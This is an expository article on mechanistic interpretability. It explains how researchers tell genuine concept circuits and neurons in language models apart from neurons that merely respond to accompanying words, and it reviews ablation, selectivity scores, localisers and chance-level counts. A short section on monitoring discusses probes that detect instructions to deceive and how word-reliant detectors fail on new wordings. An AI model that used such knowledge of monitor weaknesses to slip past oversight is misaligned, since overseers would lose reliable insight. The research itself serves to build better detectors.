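# Identifying circuits in language models and separating them from sensitivity to words

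## Neurons, circuits and word-level cues in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. In language models, some researchers look for individual neurons, or small connected groups of units called circuits, that do an identifiable job, such as representing a loop in program code or a grammatical category like the plural. A persistent difficulty is that prompts about a concept tend to share vocabulary, so a neuron that responds to all of them may be responding to the vocabulary alone.

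*CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of separating circuits from sensitivity to words with the Python keyword `for`. When a code model processes the line `for x in items:`, some of its neurons become active. They may be responding to the loop, a structure with a variable, a collection to step through and an indented body, or to the three letters. On ordinary code the two hypotheses predict the same activity, because the letters and the loop appear together. The predictions differ on `msg = "wait for input"`, or on a comment that contains the word, because neither has a loop. A neuron should be active there if it responds to the letters, but not if it responds to loops.

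The keyword `for` is a word-level cue, which is a word, word part or short phrase that tends to accompany a concept in text. Lexical sensitivity is a response to such a cue whether or not the concept is present. A neuron can respond to both the cue and the concept, for example weakly to the letters and strongly to the loop. In Python, `for` also appears in comprehensions such as `[x * 2 for x in items]`, which step through a collection but are not loop statements. Whether a "loop" neuron should respond to comprehensions depends on the definition of a loop, which the experimenter has to choose before looking at any neuron.

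### From text to the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their components step by step. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or symbols, and an embedding matrix supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Tokens do not correspond exactly to words. In the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, for example, `for` at the left margin and `for` after an indent are different tokens. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, found their vectors no more similar than a random pair, so even detecting this word takes some computation.

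Each token position then has its own running total, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to the total: the output of an attention block and the output of an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) the attention output, m(i) the MLP output, and r(0) the token's embedding. The formula leaves out a rescaling step before each block. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the total into one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

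Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query vector at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the value vector from the key's position the head adds to the residual stream at the current position. The MLP block works on each position separately.

If `for` is the same token in a loop and in a comment, it has the same embedding in both, so any difference between the two at that token has to come through attention from earlier tokens, such as the `#` that opens the comment. `for` can't attend to the loop's variable, collection or body, because they come later. A researcher's findings therefore depend on the read position, the token position at which a neuron's activation is recorded. Only the preceding context can influence an activation recorded at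 `for`, but the whole loop can influence one recorded at the last token of the prompt.

### Two places to look for a neuron

In the original design, the MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix that widens it, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix that narrows the result again. Many recent models use a gated version, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed after it gave lower prediction error than the ungated block in a comparison at equal size. With the matrix names from *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024), the computation has two steps:

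h = Swish(x W_gate) ⊗ (x W_up)

m = h W_down

Here x is the vector that enters the block, ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to zero for strongly negative z and close to z for strongly positive z. If an entry of h has a gate value of 2 and an up value of 3, it equals about 1.76 × 3, or 5.3. With a gate value of −4 and the same up value, the gate is nearly closed and the entry is about −0.2. An open gate with a negative up value can give a large negative entry, so "active" in such a model cannot simply mean "above zero".

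Each entry of h is a neuron, one unit of the MLP's hidden layer. Its output at a token position is a single number, called its activation. OpenCoder-1.5B has 24 layers of 6,144 neurons, 147,456 in all, and in *Calibrated concept profiles* Wilam records their activations before the down-projection (the multiplication by W_down). In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam instead uses "neuron" for one entry of m, after the down-projection. The eight-layer model in that study has 2,048 of these values per layer.

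Each entry of the layer's output m is a weighted sum of neuron activations rather than the activation of a single neuron, so it can be zero even when the neurons are active. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and their weights to an entry are 0.5 and −1.5, the entry is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0.

There is also reason to expect individual entries of h to be meaningful, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which makes those axes matter to the computation. If a network has no such function between two matrices, one could rotate the vectors after the first matrix and undo the rotation in the second without changing the output, so no axis is special. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the axes that the architecture singles out a "privileged basis", and they normally reserve the word "neuron" for these axes.

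When Arora and colleagues looked for the units behind subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using entries of h gave circuits about 100 times smaller than using entries of m. The *CSP-Atlas* model is designed so that most entries of m are exactly zero, which probably makes an entry of m easier to interpret there than in an ordinary model. Each entry is still a sum, so the *CSP-Atlas* counts are not comparable with counts of neurons in the hidden layer.

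### Concepts that share neurons

A concept-selective neuron responds more to inputs containing a concept than to comparison inputs, by a stated score and threshold. It may also respond to many other things. Clean matches between one neuron and one concept seem to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage and colleagues. A neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic.

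The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in a tiny network that had to fit five input features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature that is present makes its neighbours look present at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 of full strength. This interference does little harm as long as two features seldom occur together.

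Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a model has enough neurons to represent each feature separately, so finding such neurons does not establish that superposition caused them.

If concepts lie along directions that cut across many neurons, one response is to learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of few components. Its encoder turns an activation vector v into a longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder D rebuilds v from z. In the standard form, training minimises

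‖v − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second adds up the absolute sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. Each entry of z is an SAE feature. SAE features are often easier to name than neurons are. But the reconstruction is imperfect, and the problem with `for` carries over unchanged: an SAE feature with the label "for loops" may be a detector of three letters.

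### From units to circuits

A circuit is a small set of a model's units (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) that accounts for a specified behaviour. Nodes can be whole attention heads, single neurons or SAE features, depending on the study. In *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give a two-node example, the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. When the input is "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", one attention head stores the information that "urs" followed the first "D", and another then uses it to raise the score of "urs" as the next token.

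Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced circuits down to single neurons. They trained models on Python code with the great majority of weights set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and a circuit of twelve nodes and nine edges is enough to do this almost perfectly. In the first MLP block, a "quote detector" neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, while a "quote type" neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the quote detector as its key to find where the string opened, and the quote type neuron as its value to copy forward which kind of quote to use.

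Both neurons respond to particular characters, which is appropriate here because the behaviour itself depends on the character. A problem arises when a researcher describes such a response as something more. Circuits in these models were roughly 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models with the same training loss, so one should not expect circuits elsewhere to be this simple.

### Correlation, effect and computation

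Work on `for` neurons can support claims of very different strength. The weakest is that a neuron's activity correlates with the concept, which can be shown by recording higher activations on loops than on comparison code. A stronger claim is that the neuron affects the output, so that changing its activation changes the model's predictions. A still stronger claim is that a connected set of neurons computes something. For example, one neuron might detect the keyword, another might detect an open string or comment, and a third might be active only when the keyword appears outside both. Showing this requires evidence about the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves.

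Correlation does not show whether a model uses a neuron to make its predictions. A neuron may track loops closely while nothing later in the network depends on it, and Wilam concedes that this may be true of some units in *CSP-Atlas*, a purely observational study. In the later *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam did set the named neurons to zero, and the model's error rose. A neuron that is active on nearly all code can also matter for predicting loops without being selective for them.

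The standard test of an effect is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value to see how the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some dataset. Suppose a neuron averages 3 on ordinary code and 5 on loops. Mean ablation over ordinary code removes only the difference of 2 that sets loops apart. Zero ablation removes all 5, including a steady 3 that later layers may depend on. It can also push the network into a state that normal input never produces, so the resulting damage may have little to do with loops. Mean ablation depends on the choice of dataset. If every prompt in the dataset contains a loop, the average is 5 and the ablation leaves the loop signal in place. Gao and colleagues averaged activations over the models' general training data.

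They also ablated every node outside a circuit by fixing it at its average, and the model still did the task. When they ablated only the circuit's own nodes in the same way, performance collapsed. Researchers score how much of the behaviour remains as faithfulness in the first test and as completeness in the second, where a score near zero is good.

Ablating a component on ordinary loops cannot show whether it detects loops or only the word `for`. The word is strong evidence that a loop is starting, so a pure word detector may contribute a great deal to predicting loop syntax, and removing it would do similar damage to removing a loop detector. Distinguishing the two requires control prompts that contain `for` without a loop, or a loop without `for`.

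### Three measures of difference and overlap

Much of the evidence comes as one of the following numbers.

- Cohen's d is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. A neuron that averages 5 on loop prompts and 3 on comparison prompts, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, has d = (5 − 3) / 2 = 1.
- Jaccard overlap is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either. Two lists of 100 neurons with 50 in common give 50 / 150 ≈ 0.33.
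- Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

Cohen's d describes a single neuron, and Jaccard overlap compares two selections of neurons. Cosine similarity compares two whole patterns of response and ignores their size, so (3, 4) and (30, 40) have a cosine of 1. The two token vectors for `for` in OpenCoder-1.5B have a cosine of 0.056.

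An overlap means little without its chance level, the value it would take if the concept had no effect. Two random selections of 5% of a model's neurons share about 5% of their members, which is a Jaccard overlap of 0.026. Confusing these two measures gives an error of about a factor of two.

### Why it matters for monitoring and editing

Someone who monitors a model through its internal activity wants a detector that responds to the concept. A detector that responds to a word gives false alarms when the word appears in harmless contexts, and it misses the concept when the wording changes. Tests that reuse the original wording will not show that the detector is responding to the word.

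*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to tell an instruction to be honest from an instruction to deceive. It had five wordings of the instruction pair and tested each probe on a wording left out of its training. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance. At layers 24 and 32, the probes scored at least 0.974 on every unfamiliar wording, but in shallower layers they scored 0.404 and 0.501 on one wording. Four of the five wordings marked the difference with opposed words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the paper suggests that the shallow probes relied on those words.

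Editing a model carries the same risk. A developer who ablates word detectors to remove a concept will disrupt harmless uses of the word, and prompts that phrase the concept differently may still elicit it. Even finding the right mechanism does not guarantee control. Barez and colleagues note that other parts of a network can compensate for a disabled component, and that an intervention that works on one model or task may fail on another.

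## Scoring neurons for their response to a concept

Researchers find neurons for a concept, such as a loop, by scoring every neuron on how well its activation separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Details vary between studies, but a complete procedure has six steps.

1. Collect inputs that contain the concept, and comparison inputs that do not.
2. Choose a read position, or a rule for combining several positions.
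3. Run the model on every input and record each neuron's activation.
4. Score each neuron on how well its activations separate the two sets.
5. Keep the neurons above a threshold, or a fixed share such as the top 1%.
6. Check the chosen neurons on inputs that played no part in choosing them.

Selecting a fixed share of neurons, such as the top 1%, always returns some neurons, even if none of them responds to the concept. The highest-scoring neurons will also tend to score lower on new inputs, because their scores are partly due to luck. The sixth step corrects for luck, but a keyword detector will still pass it if the new loops also contain `for`.

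### Read position and comparison set

The first two steps can determine which neurons score highest. In an invented example, a keyword neuron has an activation of 6 at `for`, a loop neuron has an activation of 4 at the colon that ends `for x in items:`, and both have an activation of 0 everywhere else. A researcher could compare the loop with an assignment, `x = items[0]`, or with a comment, `# wait for items`, and could record either the highest activation in each prompt or the activation at its last token.

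| Activation recorded | Comparison input | Keyword neuron: difference | Loop neuron: difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest in prompt | Assignment | 6 | 4 |
| Highest in prompt | Comment | 0 | 4 |
| Last token | Assignment | 0 | 4 |
| Last token | Comment | 0 | 4 |

The keyword neuron scores highest only in the first row. Reading activations at the last token doesn't solve the problem in general, because attention carries information forward. Another neuron could be active at the last token whenever `for` appeared earlier, and only the comment would distinguish it from a neuron that responds to the concept.

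A third option is to average over all tokens, but this dilutes a signal that is present at only a few of them. The keyword neuron's value of 6 becomes 1.2 in a prompt of five tokens and 0.1 in a prompt of sixty. Taking the maximum preserves such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared the three rules on text about environmental, social and governance matters. The last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum worked best for social and governance content, so no single rule seems to suit every concept.

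### What the scores reward

Cohen's d is a common score. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), for example, requires a d above 2 before it counts a neuron as selective for one sense of a word. Other studies use the t-statistic from Welch's t-test:

t = (mean_P − mean_N) / √(s_P²/n_P + s_N²/n_N)

Here P is the set of inputs with the concept, N is the comparison set, s is a standard deviation and n is a number of inputs. If both sets have n inputs, t equals d × √(n/2), so the two scores rank neurons identically within a study. They are not interchangeable between studies, because t also depends on n. For example, a d of 1 gives a t of 2.2 with 10 inputs per set and 11.0 with 240.

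High scores are also more likely to occur by chance when the sets are small. If every activation were normally distributed noise, the top 1% of neurons would still have a d above about 1.1 with 10 inputs per set, compared with about 0.2 with 240 inputs.

Average precision uses only the order of the activations. The researcher ranks all inputs from the highest activation to the lowest. At each input that contains the concept, they calculate the fraction of inputs up to and including that one that contain it. The score is the mean of these fractions. Suppose the concept is loops, and ranking six prompts by a neuron's activation gives loop, comparison, loop, loop, comparison, comparison. The fractions at the three loops are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4, so the score is 0.81. A perfect ranking scores 1. In a long list, a random ranking scores roughly the share of inputs that contain the concept, which is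 0.5 when the two sets are equal in size and about 0.29 when 400 inputs contain the concept and 1,000 don't.

The two kinds of score can disagree. Suppose a neuron has activations of 1, 2 and 3 on three loops and 0 on three comparison prompts. Its average precision is 1 and its d is 2.8. If the strongest response rises from 3 to 30, average precision stays at 1 but d falls to 0.9, because the spread grows faster than the mean. Neither score, in its usual form, will pick out a neuron that becomes less active on loops.

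### Expert units

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020) used average precision to look for "expert units", individual units that can classify sentences by concept. They took each unit's highest activation in a sentence as its prediction. The units were outputs of linear layers in both the attention and MLP blocks, so only some correspond to MLP neurons.

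The concepts were 1,641 dictionary senses of words. For 1,344 of them, the comparison sentences did not contain the keyword. For the other 297, the comparison sentences used the keyword in a different meaning, such as "note" in music against "note" as a reminder. This second set serves as control prompts because it keeps the keyword but removes the concept. A pure keyword detector would separate the sentences perfectly for the first set of concepts but do no better than chance for the second.

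In RoBERTa-Large, the best unit scored above 0.90 for almost every concept whose comparison sentences lacked the keyword. When the comparison sentences contained the keyword, the best scores varied widely and many concepts had no good expert. In GPT-2 Large, 202 of the 1,344 concepts whose comparison sentences lacked the keyword had a unit that passed a threshold of 0.997. Only 10 of the 297 whose comparison sentences contained it had a unit that passed a looser threshold of 0.985. Three smaller models showed higher percentages for the 297, but the unequal thresholds make that comparison hard to interpret. The large models' results are what one would expect if many experts detect words, but they could also arise because telling two senses apart takes several units, a possibility that Suau and colleagues raise.

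Forcing 60 of the experts for "bird" to stay active while GPT-2 Large generated text made it write about house sparrows. With 200 forced, it mostly repeated the word "bird". The units affect the output, but these results do not show whether they represent the animal or promote the word.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, tested how much the choice of experts depends on the sentences used. They extracted experts from eight different random samples and found a Jaccard overlap of about 0.8, so two lists of equal length share about 89% of their members. Doubling the comparison set from 1,000 to 2,000 sentences made the choice less stable at strict thresholds. One explanation they offer is that a larger set is more likely to include sentences related to the concept, since a sentence about cats may also mention dogs.

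This stability suggests that the choice of sentences matters little, but it doesn't rule out that the experts respond to particular words. A model wrote the sentences for each concept, so the samples for "cat" presumably shared the word "cat". Some evidence suggests that the experts respond to more than the name. In the largest model, Pythia 12B, the overlap between two concepts' experts correlated at 0.79 with human ratings of how similar the concepts are, while the similarity of the words' final-layer vectors correlated at most at 0.25. Neurons that detected only the words "cat" and "dog" would not overlap in this way, although neurons that detected shared vocabulary such as "pet" might. A good control would be to test the experts on descriptions of a cat that use neither its name nor the usual vocabulary.

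### Localiser contrasts

Neuroscientists find the brain regions behind an ability with a localiser, which compares stimuli that require the ability with closely matched stimuli that do not. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes a localiser for theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe) that compares stories about a person's false belief with stories about pictures that contain false information.

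In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 18 language models. They compared each unit's activation at the final token of 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and kept the units with the highest t-values. A unit here is one entry of the residual stream after a layer, not an MLP neuron. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer has 131,072 units, so its top 1% contains 1,310.

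They then ablated the chosen units in 10 of the models and compared the damage with the effect of ablating the same number of random units. In a demonstration, five models continued "The quick brown fox" with gibberish after losing the top 1% of units, but four of the five still finished the phrase correctly after losing random units instead. Across three benchmarks of linguistic ability, removing the chosen 0.125% of units lowered performance with an effect size of d = 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units.

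The word-level cue in this contrast is the presence of real words. Scrambled sentences are the natural control because they keep the words and remove the structure, while nonsense sentences keep the structure but use invented nouns and verbs. AlKhamissi and colleagues recorded responses to both and found a pattern like that of human language areas, which respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words and nonsense sentences, and least to scrambled non-words. "Language-selective" units therefore seem to have some sensitivity to familiar words. A researcher who wanted units that respond to sentence structure alone would do better to use scrambled sentences as the comparison set.

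*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects to the ablation itself, because zeroing units can do unrelated damage and the experiment did not check that the harm was specific to language. The objection seems sound, since AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot perform any task posed in words.

The same team tried localisers for theory of mind and for demanding reasoning, this time averaging over all tokens. They found specialised units for theory of mind in only four of ten models, and for reasoning in only three. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. Ablating the top 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random units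 or those with the lowest t-values. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the lowest-scoring units did more damage than ablating the top ones. Ablating units from the arithmetic localiser also harmed theory-of-mind performance more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localiser.

Jamaa and colleagues treat the lowest-scoring units as the least involved in the task. By the formula for t, however, these units respond more strongly to the comparison set, so they may also carry relevant information. The stimuli are another weakness. The theory-of-mind localiser has only 10 stories per set. The arithmetic localiser contrasts sums on numbers from 100 to 200 with sums on numbers from 1 to 20, so a unit that only detects three-digit numbers would also score highly. Testing the unit on a sentence about bus routes 151 and 192, or on the easy sum 100 + 100, would reveal this.

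Closer matching leaves less room for such cues. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. They chose the top 1% of residual-stream units separately on two halves of the pairs, and the two choices shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. The overlap expected by chance is 1%, and it was 1.03% when they gave grammatical sentences arbitrary labels instead. Ablating the chosen units lowered accuracy on pairs not used to choose them by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units, though the average drop ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across models.

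Kryvosheieva and colleagues also ran a lexical control, swapping nouns or verbs for others of similar length and frequency while leaving the grammar intact. The units that responded to the swap overlapped by 13.33% with the units for agreement, such as that between subject and verb. Units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, while agreement units overlapped by only 6% to 8% with units for other grammatical phenomena. The researchers conclude that the agreement units primarily capture syntax. However, the agreement units overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the word-swap units, and they overlapped more with the word-swap units than with units for other grammar.

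### Personality traits: shifting a reading and shifting an answer

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, applied average precision to the Big Five personality traits. They used the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire as inputs, each belonging to one trait. For each trait, the statements for the other four served as the comparison set. The prompt listed the five trait names and asked the model to answer with one of them. At the final token, they recorded each MLP neuron's value before the nonlinearity.

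They then intervened on the top 30% of neurons for a trait, raising them to the 99th percentile of their values on that trait's statements and reducing the neurons for the correct trait to a low value. They measured the effect inside the model with a linear probe on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For some traits, the probe's reading moved to the target trait in more than 80% of cases. The model's answers moved less, by up to roughly 50%, and often to a trait that was not the target, especially extraversion. Intervening on layer 16 alone had almost no effect on the answers.

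So shifting the internal reading did shift the output, but less reliably, and the output was a single label rather than free text. The intervention also changed 30% of this model's MLP neurons, about 138,000, so its success is weak evidence about any individual neuron.

Word-level cues can affect these scores in two ways. First, statements about extraversion share vocabulary such as "outgoing", so a neuron could score well by responding to those words. A sentence about an outgoing chairman who is leaving the post would be one control, and a description of a sociable person without any of the usual adjectives would be another. Second, activations are read at the final token, where the model is about to produce a trait name, so a neuron that promotes the word "Extraversion" would also score well. Replacing the trait names with arbitrary letters, and changing the letters between prompts, would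 distinguish such a neuron from one that represents the trait.

### Defining a concept by a word list

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, choose neurons by their effect on words instead of by their activation. For the concept of hate, they averaged GPT-2 Large's final-layer activations over 2,000 hateful comments to get one concept vector, and fed it to the model in place of a token's embedding. They then removed each neuron in turn, converted its layer's output directly into word probabilities, and calculated

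E = Σ |log p_removed(w) − log p_original(w)|

where the sum runs over a list of target words w. The neurons with the largest E are the concept neurons. Using one averaged vector saves a great deal of computation, because there is no need to repeat the removals for every example.

The score is defined by a word list, so the cue is part of the definition. The score for hate also doesn't compare the target words with other words, so a neuron can score highly without any particular connection to hate. For example, if removing a neuron makes one unrelated word so likely that the probability of nearly every other word halves, each target word's log-probability falls by 0.69, and a list of 20 words gives a score of 13.9.

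Kavuri and colleagues removed the top ten neurons and tested the model on the last token of ten hateful sentences. The correct token's average probability was 0.000005, which is below the 0.00002 it would get if the model spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. They take the drop as evidence that the neurons represent hate speech, but general damage to the model would cause the same drop, and the results suggest that this may have happened. Running the test on ordinary sentences would distinguish the two explanations.

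The gender experiment is more convincing because it includes a comparison. The score for male neurons subtracts their effect on feminine words from their effect on masculine ones. Removing 11 male neurons cut the model's accuracy at identifying men in short biographies from 98% to 5%, while accuracy for women rose from 95% to 99%. Removing 11 female neurons had the opposite effect. These results are strong evidence that the neurons influence gendered words, but weaker evidence about stereotypes, because the accuracy measure also compares the probabilities of masculine and feminine words.

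In a separate test on 561 sentence pairs from an Indian dataset, removing 11 male neurons reduced the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence from 61.3% to 50.3%. A model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%. Stereotyped sentences without gendered words would test the concept better. For hate, the equivalent controls are a hateful comment that contains none of the listed words and a news report that quotes the words without endorsing them.

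## Counting specialised neurons in each layer

A specialisation count is the number of neurons in a layer whose score for a concept passes a threshold. A researcher scores every neuron in the model, applies the same threshold to all of them, and counts the neurons that pass in each layer. The counts usually rise and fall across layers, and researchers often infer that the model has a circuit for the concept in the layers where the count is highest.

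This reading holds only if the count exceeds what chance would produce, the neurons respond to the concept rather than to a word that accompanies it, the model uses their activations, and the neurons work together. Counting can settle only the first of these conditions.

The architecture also gives reason to doubt that a high count indicates a circuit. Neurons in the same MLP layer have no connections to one another. They read from the residual stream and add to it in parallel, so only later units can use their output. A hundred loop neurons in layer 12 could therefore be a hundred separate detectors. A low count doesn't rule out a circuit either. In the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues traced, the detectors were two neurons in the first MLP block.

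### The chance level of a count

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, 458,752 in all. Suppose a researcher tests each neuron for a difference between loops and comparison code, and keeps those with p < 0.001. A neuron with no real difference has a 0.001 probability of passing, so even if no neuron had a real difference, the researcher would expect 458,752 × 0.001 ≈ 459 to pass, or about 14 a layer. At p < 0.05, the expected number is about 22,900, or 717 a layer.

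The chance counts would also differ between layers. If the neurons were independent, the standard deviation would be about √14.3 ≈ 3.8, and the highest of the 32 layers would typically reach about 22. Chance alone would therefore produce a peak about 50% above the average. Real neurons are not independent, which can make chance peaks even higher. For example, if the loop prompts are slightly longer than the others, every neuron that is sensitive to length may pass at once.

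A count at a fixed p-value threshold also grows with the number of prompts, because t does. A neuron with a small difference of d = 0.2 has a t of 1.0 with 50 prompts per set and 6.3 with 2,000. Since p < 0.001 requires a t of about 3.3, the neuron is counted only in the larger study. Counts from studies of different sizes are therefore not comparable unless the researchers also require a minimum d.

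The Benjamini–Hochberg correction can compensate for the number of tests by limiting the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) applied it to 72 tests, one per label. Each tested whether steering a model with a chosen set of neurons differed from steering it with random sets of the same size. Before the correction, 43 labels were significant at p < 0.05, compared with about four expected by chance. After the correction, 42 were. Random sets give a chance level for the effect of a fixed number of neurons, but a count of specialised neurons needs a separate estimate of how many would qualify by chance.

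### Shuffled labels and fixed totals

Shuffling the labels gives a chance count for each layer without assuming that neurons are independent or that their activations follow a particular distribution. The researcher keeps the recorded activations but randomly reassigns the labels "loop" and "comparison" among the prompts, then repeats the whole selection and counts the neurons that pass in each layer. After many shuffles, the average for a layer is its chance count, and the spread shows how much the count varies by chance.

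A count of specialised neurons cannot be negative, so its expected value is above zero even when the two variables are unrelated. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, used 10,000 shuffles because some of its measures have the same property.

Each layer's count should be compared with the count expected by chance in that layer. In an invented example, layers 3 and 20 both have 60 neurons that pass the test. Over 1,000 shuffles, layer 3 averages 4 passing neurons and never exceeds 15, while layer 20 averages 40 and reaches 60 or more in 120 shuffles. Layer 3's count is therefore far above chance, but layer 20's has a p-value of about 0.12, which is weak evidence of specialisation.

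Shuffling the labels does not control for words. If every loop prompt contains `for` and no comparison prompt does, randomly reassigning them breaks their link with the keyword as well as with the loop. Two hundred neurons that detect the keyword would then exceed the shuffled count by just as much as two hundred neurons that detect loops.

Some studies keep a fixed number of neurons instead of applying a threshold. Keeping the top 1% of neurons in Llama-3-8B gives a total of about 4,588 for any concept, and would give the same total for shuffled labels. Only the distribution across layers can be informative, and it can be compared with the average of 143 per layer expected from choosing neurons at random. If a study keeps the top 1% within each layer, the distribution is also fixed in advance.

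### Neurons for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, looked for neurons that help Llama-3-8B predict four classes of word. They truncated sentences from the British National Corpus and had another model complete each fragment ten times. They kept a fragment only if the original next word and all ten completions belonged to the same class. The final set had 2,000 fragments each for nouns and verbs, 500 for adjectives and 300 for adverbs, and they used half of it to find neurons.

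Their "neuron" is an entry of x W_up, which is multiplied by the gate to give the neuron's activation. They measured its contribution to the predicted word with integrated gradients, raising the value from zero to its actual level in ten steps and adding up how sensitive the word's probability was to it at each step. For each fragment, they kept the top 5% of contributors in each layer, about 700 neurons. For each word class, they then took the 100 neurons that were most often in this top 5%.

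A neuron can be among the 100 for several classes, so a layer could have anything from 100 to 400 candidates. In practice layers had between 150 and 246, and the total was 6,623. A chi-squared test then compared how often each candidate appeared for each class (O) with the number expected from the mix of fragments (E):

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a neuron is a top contributor on 480 of the 2,400 fragments. The expected numbers are 200 for nouns, 200 for verbs, 50 for adjectives and 30 for adverbs. If the observed numbers are 240, 160, 50 and 30, χ² is 8 + 8 = 16, above the 7.8 needed for p < 0.05. The neuron passes the test, but "specialised" seems too strong a word for its mild preference, since it contributes to 24% of the noun predictions and 16% of the verb predictions.

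A total of 5,228 neurons passed, or 1.1% of the model's neurons. This number depends heavily on the choice of 100 per class. It was 2,527 with 50 and 10,612 with 200. The distribution across layers is more stable. The count fell from 181 in layer 1 to about 100 in layers 9 to 12, rose to 231 in layer 24, and dropped to 84 and 97 in the last two layers. Layer 24 had the highest count at all three settings.

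The researchers tried a second chi-squared test, a test of independence, which accounts for the fragments on which a neuron did not appear. They then trained a classifier for each layer to predict the class of the next word based on which key neurons were among the top contributors.

| Layer | Candidates | Passed the main test | Passed the test of independence | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
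| 1 | 223 | 181 | 192 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 174 | 89 | 112 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 246 | 231 | 238 | 0.93 |
| 31 | 150 | 84 | 125 | 0.91 |
| 32 | 202 | 97 | 177 | 0.90 |

The choice of test matters most at the end of the network. The last layer's count is 42% of the peak with the main test and 74% with the test of independence, so the steep drop after layer 24 is partly due to the choice of test. The count is also a poor measure of how much information a layer holds. Layer 31 has fewer than half as many key neurons as layer 1, but its classifier is far more accurate. The accuracies may be too high, because a neuron's contribution depends on the word that the model predicted, which gives the classifier indirect access to the answer.

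Saki Norouzi and colleagues did not shuffle the class labels to see how many candidates would pass by chance. A 5% chance rate would mean 331 of the 6,623 candidates, but the true rate is probably higher because they chose candidates that often appeared with a class and then tested them on the same fragments. Still, 79% passed, so many of them seem very likely to have a real association with the next word.

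They also disabled the key neurons and checked how often the predicted word changed class. The class changed in 46.3% of cases for verbs, 22.3% for nouns, 59.2% for adjectives and 37% for adverbs, an average of 41.2%. Disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6% of cases on average. The key neurons clearly affect the output, but the researchers had selected them for their large contributions to predictions, so disabling them should do more damage than disabling random neurons even if they have nothing to do with grammar. A fairer comparison would use neurons with equally large contributions but no preference for a class. It would also help to know whether the model still produced sensible text.

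None of this distinguishes sensitivity to a word class from sensitivity to particular words. The researchers sorted the fragments by the class of the next word, but each class is made up of particular words. A neuron that promotes "be" after "will" could therefore appear often in the verb list without representing verbs in general.

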